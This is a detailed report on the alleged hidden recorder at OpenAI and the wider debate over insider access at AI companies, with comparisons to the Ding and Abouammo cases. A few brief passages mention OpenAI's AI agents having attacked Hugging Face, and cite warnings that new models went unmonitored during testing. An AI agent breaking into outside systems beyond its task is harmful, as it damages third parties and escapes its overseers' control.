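But prosecutors do not allege that the royal told Alfozan to record anything, and the messages they have made public look like recruitment for a job. The royal repeatedly asked when Alfozan would leave OpenAI, and Alfozan answered that he would not leave until his stock had vested. A spy's handler would normally want an informant to stay inside the company, where he is far more useful. The alleged method, which involved a $14 hobbyist board and a chatbot account in Alfozan's wife's name, doesn't look like the work of an intelligence service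 either, although governments do sometimes use amateurs.

Commercial advantage fits more of the evidence. Alfozan was a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm that also lists a Saudi prince as a partner, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CNBC. Nobody has accused the prince of anything. An engineer about to join an AI venture, or to invest in several, could profit from knowing what OpenAI planned to build and which research had failed. Moon also reported alleged uploads to Dropbox and photographs of confidential files, which make more sense for someone who wanted to use the material later than for someone listening out of curiosity.

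But he had a lot to lose. OpenAI had raised his salary from $325,000 to $385,000 and had granted him equity worth $2.2 million when he joined, according to 凤凰网. He was also weeks away from his citizenship interview. The royal apparently wanted to hire him even without stolen secrets. Prosecutors have not publicly identified a buyer, a business plan that used the recordings, or anyone who received them.

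A private motive is the least tested explanation. Only dozens of the hundreds of audio files are recordings from OpenAI, and prosecutors have not described the rest. If the others are of family dinners and lectures, he might simply record everything. He also owned a stake in the company, which gave him a personal interest in its leaders' plans. But habit doesn't explain why someone would hide a microphone in a room he had no right to enter, or try to encrypt the recordings. OpenAI has also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the office, which would be a lot of effort if he were only curious. His lawyers don't need to offer a motive, since he denies the charge.

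The public evidence doesn't support a precise ranking of the possible motives, but commercial advantage requires the fewest unproven steps. It also overlaps with espionage. If the Saudi state owned the venture Alfozan was considering, the same act could have helped both his career and a foreign government.

### The charges that prosecutors have not brought

By late October, federal investigators were considering a charge of economic espionage, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). They were examining whether Alfozan had planned to share OpenAI's information with Saudi officials. The article does not report that he shared any.

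Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) means taking, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that acts for one. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan had this intent or knowledge, but not that Saudi Arabia asked for the information or ever got it. A friendly exchange about a job is weak evidence of what he intended or knew. Who owned and controlled the AI venture would matter a great deal.

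Ordinary trade secret theft (§ 1832) doesn't require a foreign government's involvement and carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and that he intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, which OpenAI's research plainly does. The audio files could most easily support this charge, if prosecutors can show that he planned to use them. They could also charge an attempt. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court held that someone can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the information was not secret, as long as he believed it was.

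Both offences would make OpenAI's security an issue at trial, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Prosecutors should be able to show this easily for a discussion in the executives' reserved room, but the defence would have a stronger argument about a meeting that dozens of engineers could join and record.

Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (§ 951) does not require a secret. The offence is agreeing to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the attorney general, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Direction or control is the hardest part to prove. Prosecutors have not described any instructions that Alfozan received, and replying "100" to a compliment from a prospective employer is not an agreement to follow orders. Of the uncharged offences,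 this looks the least supported by the evidence prosecutors have made public.

Reports up to 3 December describe only the original count of intercepting conversations. Federal rules do not allow a felony trial on a complaint alone, so the plea and the trial date imply that a grand jury has indicted Alfozan or that he has waived indictment. Jury selection is still due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors could ask a grand jury to add charges before then, though a trade secret charge would give the defence a good reason to ask for more time.

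## What researchers and the industry concluded from the case

On 14 October, the day after the Justice Department announced the charge, DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in the government technology trade publication Nextgov/FCW that researchers saw the alleged recording attempt as a reason for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. By then the public knew about the recorder, the chatbot prompts and the camera footage from 5 October. Prosecutors had not yet disclosed Alfozan's messages with a Saudi royal or the audio files on his computer.

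Even that early, someone who studies insider threats can judge whether the alleged method is plausible and which ordinary safeguards would have stopped it if the complaint is accurate. But nobody outside the investigation could know whether it was accurate or which safeguards OpenAI already had, and a single complaint can't show how often employees of AI companies do this. Reporters also tend to call people who have been warning about a problem for years, so the opinions they quote after an arrest may not be a response to the case.

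Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher known for his warnings about AI, said on a podcast the week before the announcement that he was "90 percent" certain China had spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026), an article about the bugging, repeated the figure but gave no evidence for it. The arrest of a Saudi engineer adds very little support to his claim about Chinese spies.

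Some commentary that week also went beyond the evidence. Bhutia stated as fact that Alfozan had planted the bug. Bhutia also wrote that Alfozan might not have obtained anything of value, but prosecutors later alleged that there were dozens of recordings, which puts that in doubt. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, wrote that the chatbot used to design the recorder was OpenAI's own, although *Fortune* had reported that this was still unknown.

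### The argument for tighter access

To get from one recorder to a general rule about employee access, the argument needs at least four premises:

1. AI companies hold secrets whose loss would harm the country as well as the company.
2. Foreign states and business rivals are trying to get those secrets.
3. Employees whom the companies trust can reach them.
4. The companies' present controls on that access are too loose.

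If all four are true, there is a good argument for narrowing access. Alfozan's case is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

The case offers modest support for the claim that AI companies' secrets matter nationally. According to the complaint, executives used the room to discuss unpublished research and OpenAI's dealings with government, but this describes the meetings in general, and nobody has published what the recorder or the audio files captured. Leavy argues that one boardroom conversation could save a rival years of research and billions of dollars. That is possible, particularly if the rival learns that an expensive approach has failed, but he gives no example, and the rival would still need the staff and computing power to use what it learned. Mehta (2026) provides better evidence in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relaying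 a Financial Times report that, according to US officials, both companies have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Banks and government agencies rely on such standards, so a hostile state would want that software.

The case provides the least evidence on whether foreign states are using employees to get these secrets, because prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with working for one. The conviction of Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee, is far stronger evidence that a government will recruit someone inside a technology company. A judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison for his part in passing users' information to the Saudi royal family, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. But because that information was about users, his case doesn't show that the Saudi government wants AI research.

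The allegations are more informative about what employees can access. If they are true, a product engineer with no role in leadership meetings could ask an internal AI tool where the executives sat, and then get into their conference room. Prosecutors also allege that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox. They have not said publicly how many of those files his job entitled him to see. That number would reveal more about OpenAI's access rules than the recorder does.

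The discovery of a recorder in one conference room can't show whether present controls are too loose across the industry. Former OpenAI employees told AsiaOne that the discovery did not surprise them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither company fully meets the third of five security levels defined by the Rand Corporation, a research institute. She thinks stopping a highly capable state such as China would take much more than the third level. According to Mehta, Anthropic conceded in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders. This deserves particular weight because Anthropic had a commercial reason not to admit it, and did so before anyone found the recorder.

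Rosen's evidence is limited here because the Rand levels measure how well a company protects its model weights. A company could reach the highest level and still have a boardroom that is easy to bug.

The argument also depends on narrower access being worth its drawbacks. Rosen says that better security would require companies to restrict employees' access, isolate systems from outside networks and tighten control over suppliers. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of AI models. We can't tell from Alfozan's case how much delay would be worth accepting.

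### Objections to drawing the lesson

*The OpenAI Recording Case Is a Governance Test* (2026), an unsigned piece in the newsletter Moveable Feed, objected that one employee's alleged conduct is not yet a reason to think OpenAI as a whole failed. This narrow point is right, since a single untried allegation does not show how common such conduct is, and Alfozan may be acquitted.

The reply is that someone planted the recorder, even if it was not Alfozan. In that case, OpenAI would have to worry about an unidentified intruder, possibly someone who was not an employee. Government officials and business partners attended meetings in the executives' room, and cleaners and repair workers may also have had access, so an acquittal could shift attention from employees' access to visitors'.

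Companies can also guard against disloyalty without believing it is common. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with a one in 10,000 chance of turning against it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 39%. If only 50 employees can reach a particular secret, the chance that one of them turns is about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how narrower access could help even if nearly everyone is honest. The calculation overstates the benefit because it assumes that disloyalty is random. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the secret would try to identify the 50 and approach one of them.

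Another objection is that nobody knows why Alfozan would have done it. More evidence on motive has emerged since October, but it doesn't settle the question. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. He booked the family's flights the same day. The note's items included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son. It is good evidence that he was planning a move to Saudi Arabia, but someone moving for an ordinary job would write the same list.

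Limits on access work whatever the motive, but the motive affects how strict they need to be. A curious employee will probably give up when denied access, whereas a state might pay or threaten someone who has it. A company that designs its security around the wrong motive could spend too little to stop a spy, or impose intelligence-agency rules on thousands of people because one of them was curious.

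Nationality is a poor substitute for knowing an employee's motive, though uncertainty about motive makes it tempting to use. Leavy reports that Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, but one person's alleged conduct is no basis for a view about Saudi engineers. A company that screened for nationality would also miss a citizen who sells secrets for money. Limits on access are better in this respect because a company can apply them to everyone doing the same job.

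The strongest objection to the researchers' conclusion, at least on the facts public in October, is that Alfozan had no permission to enter the room. If he planted the recorder, he broke an existing access rule, and a stricter rule would not necessarily have stopped him. Access control can fairly be said to include locks as well as rules, but the recommendation would then be for OpenAI to enforce the limits it already had. That would be cheaper and less disruptive than cutting back what thousands of employees are allowed to see.

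The audio files weaken this objection. If Alfozan made many of those recordings in meetings he was entitled to attend, his authorised access would matter, and it would be reasonable to question how many people were invited to such meetings. The researchers had recommended narrower access more than a month before the allegation that best supports it became public.

OpenAI found the recorder about two days after its estimated installation, which could suggest that its security worked. Finding it may have taken some care, since prosecutors allege that Alfozan had set up the device so that it would not appear in the television's settings, according to ABC News. But the device could have recorded several meetings in two days, and finding it would not undo a leak. If the September recordings are what prosecutors say they are, someone had been recording at OpenAI for weeks before staff found anything.

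A discovery like this is hard to interpret because a company that searches its rooms carefully will find more devices than one that never looks. The absence of similar reports from other AI companies could mean that their employees have planted no devices or that nobody has looked for them.

### How officials described the case

Government officials and researchers drew different lessons from the case. In the Department of Justice release, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the case showed the importance of "winning the global super intelligence race", and praised President Trump for creating a Super Intelligence Force. FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting American "SI innovation" one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. US Attorney Craig Missakian spoke of national security instead, and presented the arrest as proof of his office's "relentless efforts".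 None of the three suggested that AI companies change how they control access.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The administration preferred the two-word spelling that autumn. Nextgov/FCW, which published DiMolfetta and Croxton's article, had reported two weeks earlier that the White House had unveiled a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with the industry. The officials were therefore linking the arrest to a policy they were already promoting. Patel also applied the term to what executives discussed in the room, which the complaint describes more broadly and plainly.

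Officials may have had reasons for concern that they could not publish, and the FBI treats technology theft as counterintelligence work. But agencies also benefit when the public sees an arrest as a victory in a global race. Their statements are good evidence of the government's priorities but weak evidence that a foreign state was involved. Six weeks later, the magistrate judge who released Alfozan said there was no spy story before him.

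Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, has since gone further than the officials in the release. She told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security. Rosen wants the government to also help them by sharing classified assessments of the threats they face and lending them specialists.

### Former intelligence officers at AI companies

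The AI companies seem to share some of the officials' view of the threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The article relays a Financial Times report of 24 November, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans.

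OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking espionage seriously before the case, as their appointments show, so not all of this was a reaction to the recorder. OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025, a month after Alfozan joined and more than a year before his arrest. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, whose members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. Even so, having experienced people in senior roles doesn't guarantee that a company's conference rooms are secure.

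Constantin reports that OpenAI's offices now have turnstiles, "tented spaces", and separate areas for private and public meeting rooms, with different access rules. It isn't clear how much of this was in place in September. The separate areas either failed to keep the recorder out or, if OpenAI created them afterwards, are the closest thing to a direct response to the case. Meta has gone further by putting its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

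Meta's closed building narrows access, as the researchers recommended. Anthropic's internal-risk staff instead monitor people who keep their access. Monitoring interferes less with research because colleagues can go on sharing results, but it relies on someone noticing a problem in time. Hiring more former intelligence officers would not by itself reduce the number of employees who can read an AI company's most valuable findings.

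Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting and access controls as well as monitoring. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning about pressure on staff is weak evidence that it has happened. The statement about false identities is more informative because Anthropic says this has already happened.

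The chief executive of Strider, which sells businesses intelligence about state-backed threats, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries, according to Constantin. The claim may well be right, and Strider probably sees attempts that never become public. But the company earns more if its customers believe the claim, and it would be useful to know how many of the threats it reports turn out to be real.

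## What current and former employees say about access inside OpenAI

Engineers and researchers who have worked at OpenAI are better placed than outside experts to say what its employees can open and read. On 3 November 2026, three weeks after the Justice Department announced the charge against Alfozan, Reuters published an investigation that drew on five unnamed people familiar with the company's security practices. They described what staff could see with the company's permission, which bears more directly on the argument for tighter access than a recorder in a room Alfozan had no right to enter.

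According to AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters story, employees began raising concerns with senior leaders and the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that OpenAI's controls were loose enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

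Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, made a similar complaint under his own name. He wrote on X that, with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He was judging the industry's incentives and gave no detail about who could open which files.

### One repository for most of the code

The most specific complaint was about where OpenAI kept its code. The five people said that most of it was in a monorepo, a single repository that holds the code and change history of many projects, rather than in a separate repository for each project. Anyone with access to the code could therefore see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

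Companies have ordinary reasons for working this way. An engineer who changes a shared component can find every program that uses it and fix them all at once, and someone who moves to a new team can start work without waiting for permission. The drawback, as *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains, is that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so anyone who can read one folder can read them all.

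Good independent evidence supports the claim that this repository exists. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, wrote on his blog the next month that the company "uses a giant monorepo". Willison (2025) quotes the passage in *Reflections on OpenAI*. French-Owen published under his own name more than a year before anyone found the recorder, so he can't have been reacting to the arrest. In July 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got into the repository through a single employee's account, less than 72 hours after finding their first flaw, according to Plumb. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had been there, then stopped and told OpenAI. They did not read the code, so their work shows that one account was enough to get in, but not how much its owner could see.

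Reuters' sources thought the repository's size and untidiness might have put off some would-be attackers in the past, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Suppose, for illustration, that a repository holds ten million lines and a person can skim 2,000 an hour. Reading it all would take that person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. About 210 agents working around the clock at the same speed would finish in a day, and agents read much faster than people do. Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that agents can find their way around code much faster than a human attacker.

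The early warnings are hard to judge because an arrangement that was a tolerable risk in 2022 could have become dangerous by 2026 without anyone changing the permissions. Executives who rejected a complaint before ChatGPT may have judged the risk correctly at the time, but still been wrong to leave the repository as it was once agents could search it.

### Research documents and internal tools

The five people had similar concerns about research documents, many of which OpenAI used to keep on GitHub and Slack. Some employees feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. One of the five and OpenAI both say the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Agreement between a critic and the company is better evidence than either statement alone, though it doesn't show how many people still have access.

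One allegation in the court filings fits these complaints better than the recorder does. Reuters reports that, according to one filing, Alfozan used OpenAI's internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He allegedly also used it to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. If the tool answered, a product engineer could learn about his leaders' diplomatic meetings by asking it, but if it refused, the allegation would be evidence that the controls worked. Prosecutors presumably know whether the tool answered, because they have quoted his questions from its records.

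Another complaint was about the internal software OpenAI uses to test its models. Three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to it did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026). A missed review can leave a flaw that lets someone in, which is a separate problem from employees having broad access.

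### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories and that the shared repository holds no model weights. This limits the damage that one engineer could do, but it doesn't contradict the five people's statement that the shared repository exposed sensitive projects, since a good deal of moderately sensitive code could have remained there.

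OpenAI said that it now reviews the testing tools regularly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) gives the same reply. The complaint was largely about the past, so there may be no disagreement here either.

The company was least specific about whether management had ignored its staff. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". Her answer doesn't settle what leaders did with the warnings they received, because a company can spend heavily on security and still reject particular warnings.

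OpenAI has put more people to work on security. One of Reuters' sources said that in August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI gave a similar figure, saying that 25% of its "product engineers" took part in a security sprint, a short, intensive effort to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says the company mobilised more than 250 people for a recent sprint. If all these figures describe the same effort, OpenAI has roughly 1,000 such engineers, and the "reassignment" may have been temporary.

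Nobody found the recorder until 30 September, so it can't have prompted the August sprint. The Hugging Face break-in in July is a likelier cause. In the sprint, OpenAI used its models to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let people do things the system should forbid. An employee who has permission to read a file doesn't need a flaw, so the company could have fixed thousands of them without reducing what its staff could see. On 2 November, the day before the Reuters story, OpenAI announced another sprint to look for weaknesses in its defences, this time with researchers from the security company Cathedral.

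### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

Employees had argued about OpenAI's security in public before. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a New York Times report based on accounts from two unnamed people and reproduced in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*.

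The executives kept the incident private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They gave little weight to the research discussions the hacker did take, although a rival might value those more than customer records. OpenAI's October 2026 statement about Alfozan had a similar gap.

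Nobody has suggested that the hacker was an employee, but the intrusion is still relevant to employees' access because an intruder who takes over an account can read whatever its owner can. Letting all staff discuss more research in one place therefore increases what a company loses in a break-in.

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later said on a podcast that OpenAI's security could not protect key secrets if foreign agents infiltrated the company, a warning that applies to insiders as much as hackers.

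OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He says that the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real motive was political. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) adds that The Information, a technology news site, reported that the alleged leak was to journalists. The public record doesn't show which side is right, but the memo could have been correct whatever the reason for his dismissal.

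According to Cyber Daily, Bourgeois also said that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, Aschenbrenner is a weaker source on the breach because he did not witness it, and his memo did not reveal it to the directors. He could still judge the security he found when he arrived, which was the main subject of his warning.

OpenAI also said in October 2024 that its defences had stopped an attack by a suspected China-based group, which had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent staff emails with malicious attachments. According to Fortune (2024), the attachments could have let the group take screenshots and steal data. This is some evidence that the company could keep outsiders out of employees' computers, though it comes from OpenAI and doesn't concern what the employees could read.

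### Information tenting

By then OpenAI had begun to restrict what its staff could see. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, the changes started in the summer of 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. The Financial Times reported the changes in July 2025.

OpenAI called its main measure "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation. The company decides who needs to be part of each sensitive project and "reads in" those people, which means briefing them and giving them access. Only they can open the project's code and data and discuss the project with one another. While OpenAI was developing o1, a reasoning model with the internal codename Strawberry, only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in shared parts of the office. Such a rule is unusual in a software company, but file permissions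 can't stop employees from sharing findings in conversation.

Staff also had to scan their fingerprints to enter certain areas, so a borrowed badge would not be enough. OpenAI kept some of its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection, which meant a thief would need physical access to them. Its other internal systems could not connect to outside networks without approval. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) calls this a "deny-by-default" approach.

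DeepSeek's release was an odd reason for these measures. OpenAI suspected the company of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone who can use ChatGPT can collect its answers without a spy or a stolen file, so tents and fingerprint scanners would not have prevented it. They could protect OpenAI against other kinds of theft, though, and the release may have persuaded executives that Chinese competitors were closer than they had thought.

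OpenAI later relaxed the tent system because the first version was too crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. For example, if an engineer had needed one test result from a secret project to finish a piece of shared software, the company would have had to either admit the engineer to the whole project, revealing far more than the job required, or refuse and delay the work. The same person said OpenAI gradually began telling more people the particular things they needed to know without telling them the rest.

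The change gave more people some access to secret projects, but each of them could have had less of it, which would be closer to the need-to-know rule than the original tents were. Whether this made OpenAI safer depends on how narrow the new permissions were, and the company has not published them.

### Lockdown and lax access at the same company

The reports of 2025 and 2026 give different impressions of access at OpenAI. McKay compared the company's offices to a classified government facility, while Reuters' sources said engineers could look at sensitive projects unrelated to their work. Both accounts can be largely true, because tenting covered selected projects while most of the code stayed in one place.

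French-Owen's account is the best evidence for this, since he saw both broad access and secrecy during the same 13 months. He described a giant shared repository, but also Slack workspaces with layers of permissions and a company so secretive that employees sometimes learned about its products from the press, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* adds that the company guarded its revenue and spending figures closely. In its reply to Reuters, OpenAI described much the same arrangement, with strict controls around its most sensitive work and a shared repository for much of the rest.

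Timing also explains some of the difference. Staff who raised concerns before ChatGPT did so before OpenAI had tents, and some of the weaknesses they described may be gone. The monorepo was still a weakness, since Hacktron's researchers reached it a year after the lockdown was reported.

SiliconANGLE reports that tenting walled off the code of key projects, but Reuters' sources said that people with access to the code could see the details of sensitive projects. Both claims can be true only if they describe different projects or different times. A dated list of the projects in the shared repository, along with the number of people who could read that repository, would resolve the conflict.

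The word "lockdown" was probably too strong. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025, the same month the press described the fingerprint scanners. If the allegations are true, he later got into the executives' conference room without permission. Either the room was not behind one of the scanners, or the scanner accepted his fingerprint, or he followed someone in.

### Weighing the accounts

Five people are a small and self-selected sample of a company that had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025. Staff who think the security is adequate have little reason to talk to a reporter. Former employees may also resent the company, and what they know goes out of date quickly. After about a year at OpenAI, French-Owen had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues, so someone who left in 2023 would be describing the company as it was before most current staff joined.

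These doubts matter less when others can check a claim. A named engineer, a team of outside researchers and OpenAI itself have all confirmed that the shared repository exists, so it hardly matters whether Reuters' sources bear a grudge. The claim that management put speed ahead of security depends much more on the sources' judgement, and a junior researcher who hears "not now" from an executive may not know what else the company was fixing that month.

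The best support for that claim comes from emails written months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two employees warned top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), and the two employees said that no new safeguards followed. Their warning predates the attack, so hindsight can't have influenced it. The story also appeared on 29 September, the day before staff found the recorder. But the emails were about supervising AI models, and the executives might have treated a complaint about file permissions differently.

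OpenAI's statements are not disinterested either. Reuters noted that extra security could complicate the company's plans to sell shares to the public, and admitting that its secrets were poorly protected could do the same. The company also has a legal reason to describe its controls as strict. A trade secret charge against Alfozan would make OpenAI's security an issue at trial, and his lawyers could cite the employees' complaints.

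## What earlier cases of insiders at technology companies show

Two earlier cases against technology workers, one at Google and one at Twitter, went to trial in the San Francisco federal court that is now handling Alfozan's case. Defence lawyers could challenge the evidence before the juries reached their verdicts, whereas nobody has questioned Reuters' sources under oath about access at OpenAI.

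### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the data centres that train large AI models, and Google gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced his indictment in 2024. He copied internal material into his own notes and began uploading the notes to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. By spring 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

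Much of this was not secret, but 2,425 pages allegedly contained trade secrets, according to The Wire China, whose account of the case draws on the trial evidence. Those pages described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding's lawyers said he was keeping personal notes to remember his work. He had taken notes since his first day, including a summary of a self-help book, but that doesn't explain why he began uploading them in the same month he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up.

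The start-up offered to make him chief technology officer that June, at about $14,000 a month. While still employed by Google, he allegedly spent almost five months in China helping the start-up raise money. He later founded his own company there. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world could build computing platforms on Google's scale, and that he was one of them.

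Google nearly caught Ding in early December, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. An investigator questioned him by video, and Ding denied looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, and an intern was swiping his badge at the California office at his request.

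Someone outside Google then told the company about the Beijing presentation. Within an hour, Google suspended Ding's access to its internal network, about 19 months after his first upload. It did not lock his laptop until the next morning, which gave him time to delete thousands of the files. The laptop's activity logs recorded the deletions. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

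Google's monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's documents counted as one of those events, his uploads made up roughly one in 1.7 million over the year. A Google security employee testified that Ding's method of copying also removed details, such as authors' names, that the software used to recognise sensitive material. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific". That criticism is harsh about the uploads but fairer about the badge, since Google could have compared the badge's location with the laptop's. That check might have raised many false alarms, though, because colleagues often swiped badges for one another, according to the intern's testimony.

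In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official calling it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria, who is also hearing Alfozan's case, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

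The main difficulty was the timing of the evidence. At a hearing in June, Chhabria pointed out that Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he meant to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If prosecutors charge Alfozan with economic espionage, they will probably have to convince the same judge that Alfozan had the necessary intent when he took the information. Timing may be less of a problem in his case, because his alleged contacts with a Saudi royal date from the same months as the recordings.

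On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them.

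Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without proving a crime to a jury, so these sanctions don't undermine Chhabria's ruling on espionage.

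### Twitter and the Saudi government

Ding looked for employers in China, whereas at Twitter an aide to a Saudi prince cultivated an employee, Ahmad Abouammo. Abouammo, a US citizen, became the company's media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa in 2013. The appeals court's opinion in his case, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describes the recruitment step by step.

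In June 2014 Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. Binasaker's first requests were routine for Abouammo's job, such as getting the prince's account verified. In London that December, he gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous Twitter account that accused the royal family of corruption, and Binasaker later emailed Abouammo a file on it.

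Abouammo's job gave him access to Profile Viewer, a tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. He used it repeatedly to open the critic's account between December 2014 and February 2015. Binasaker sent $100,000 that February to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name, and the opinion lists two more $100,000 payments after Abouammo left Twitter in May. *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (Raymond, 2026) mentions only two payments in total.

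Nobody recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, so prosecutors had no direct proof that Abouammo passed on what he saw. The jury had to infer it from Twitter's records of what he opened, the dates of the payments and his behaviour when FBI agents visited his home in October 2018. He told them the watch was worth about $500. He then went upstairs and, while they waited, created a false invoice to explain one of the payments.

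At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi Arabia had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, for satire he posted on Twitter. The convictions did not depend on whether Abouammo had identified this man. But her testimony illustrates how a leaked user record may harm the user much more than the company.

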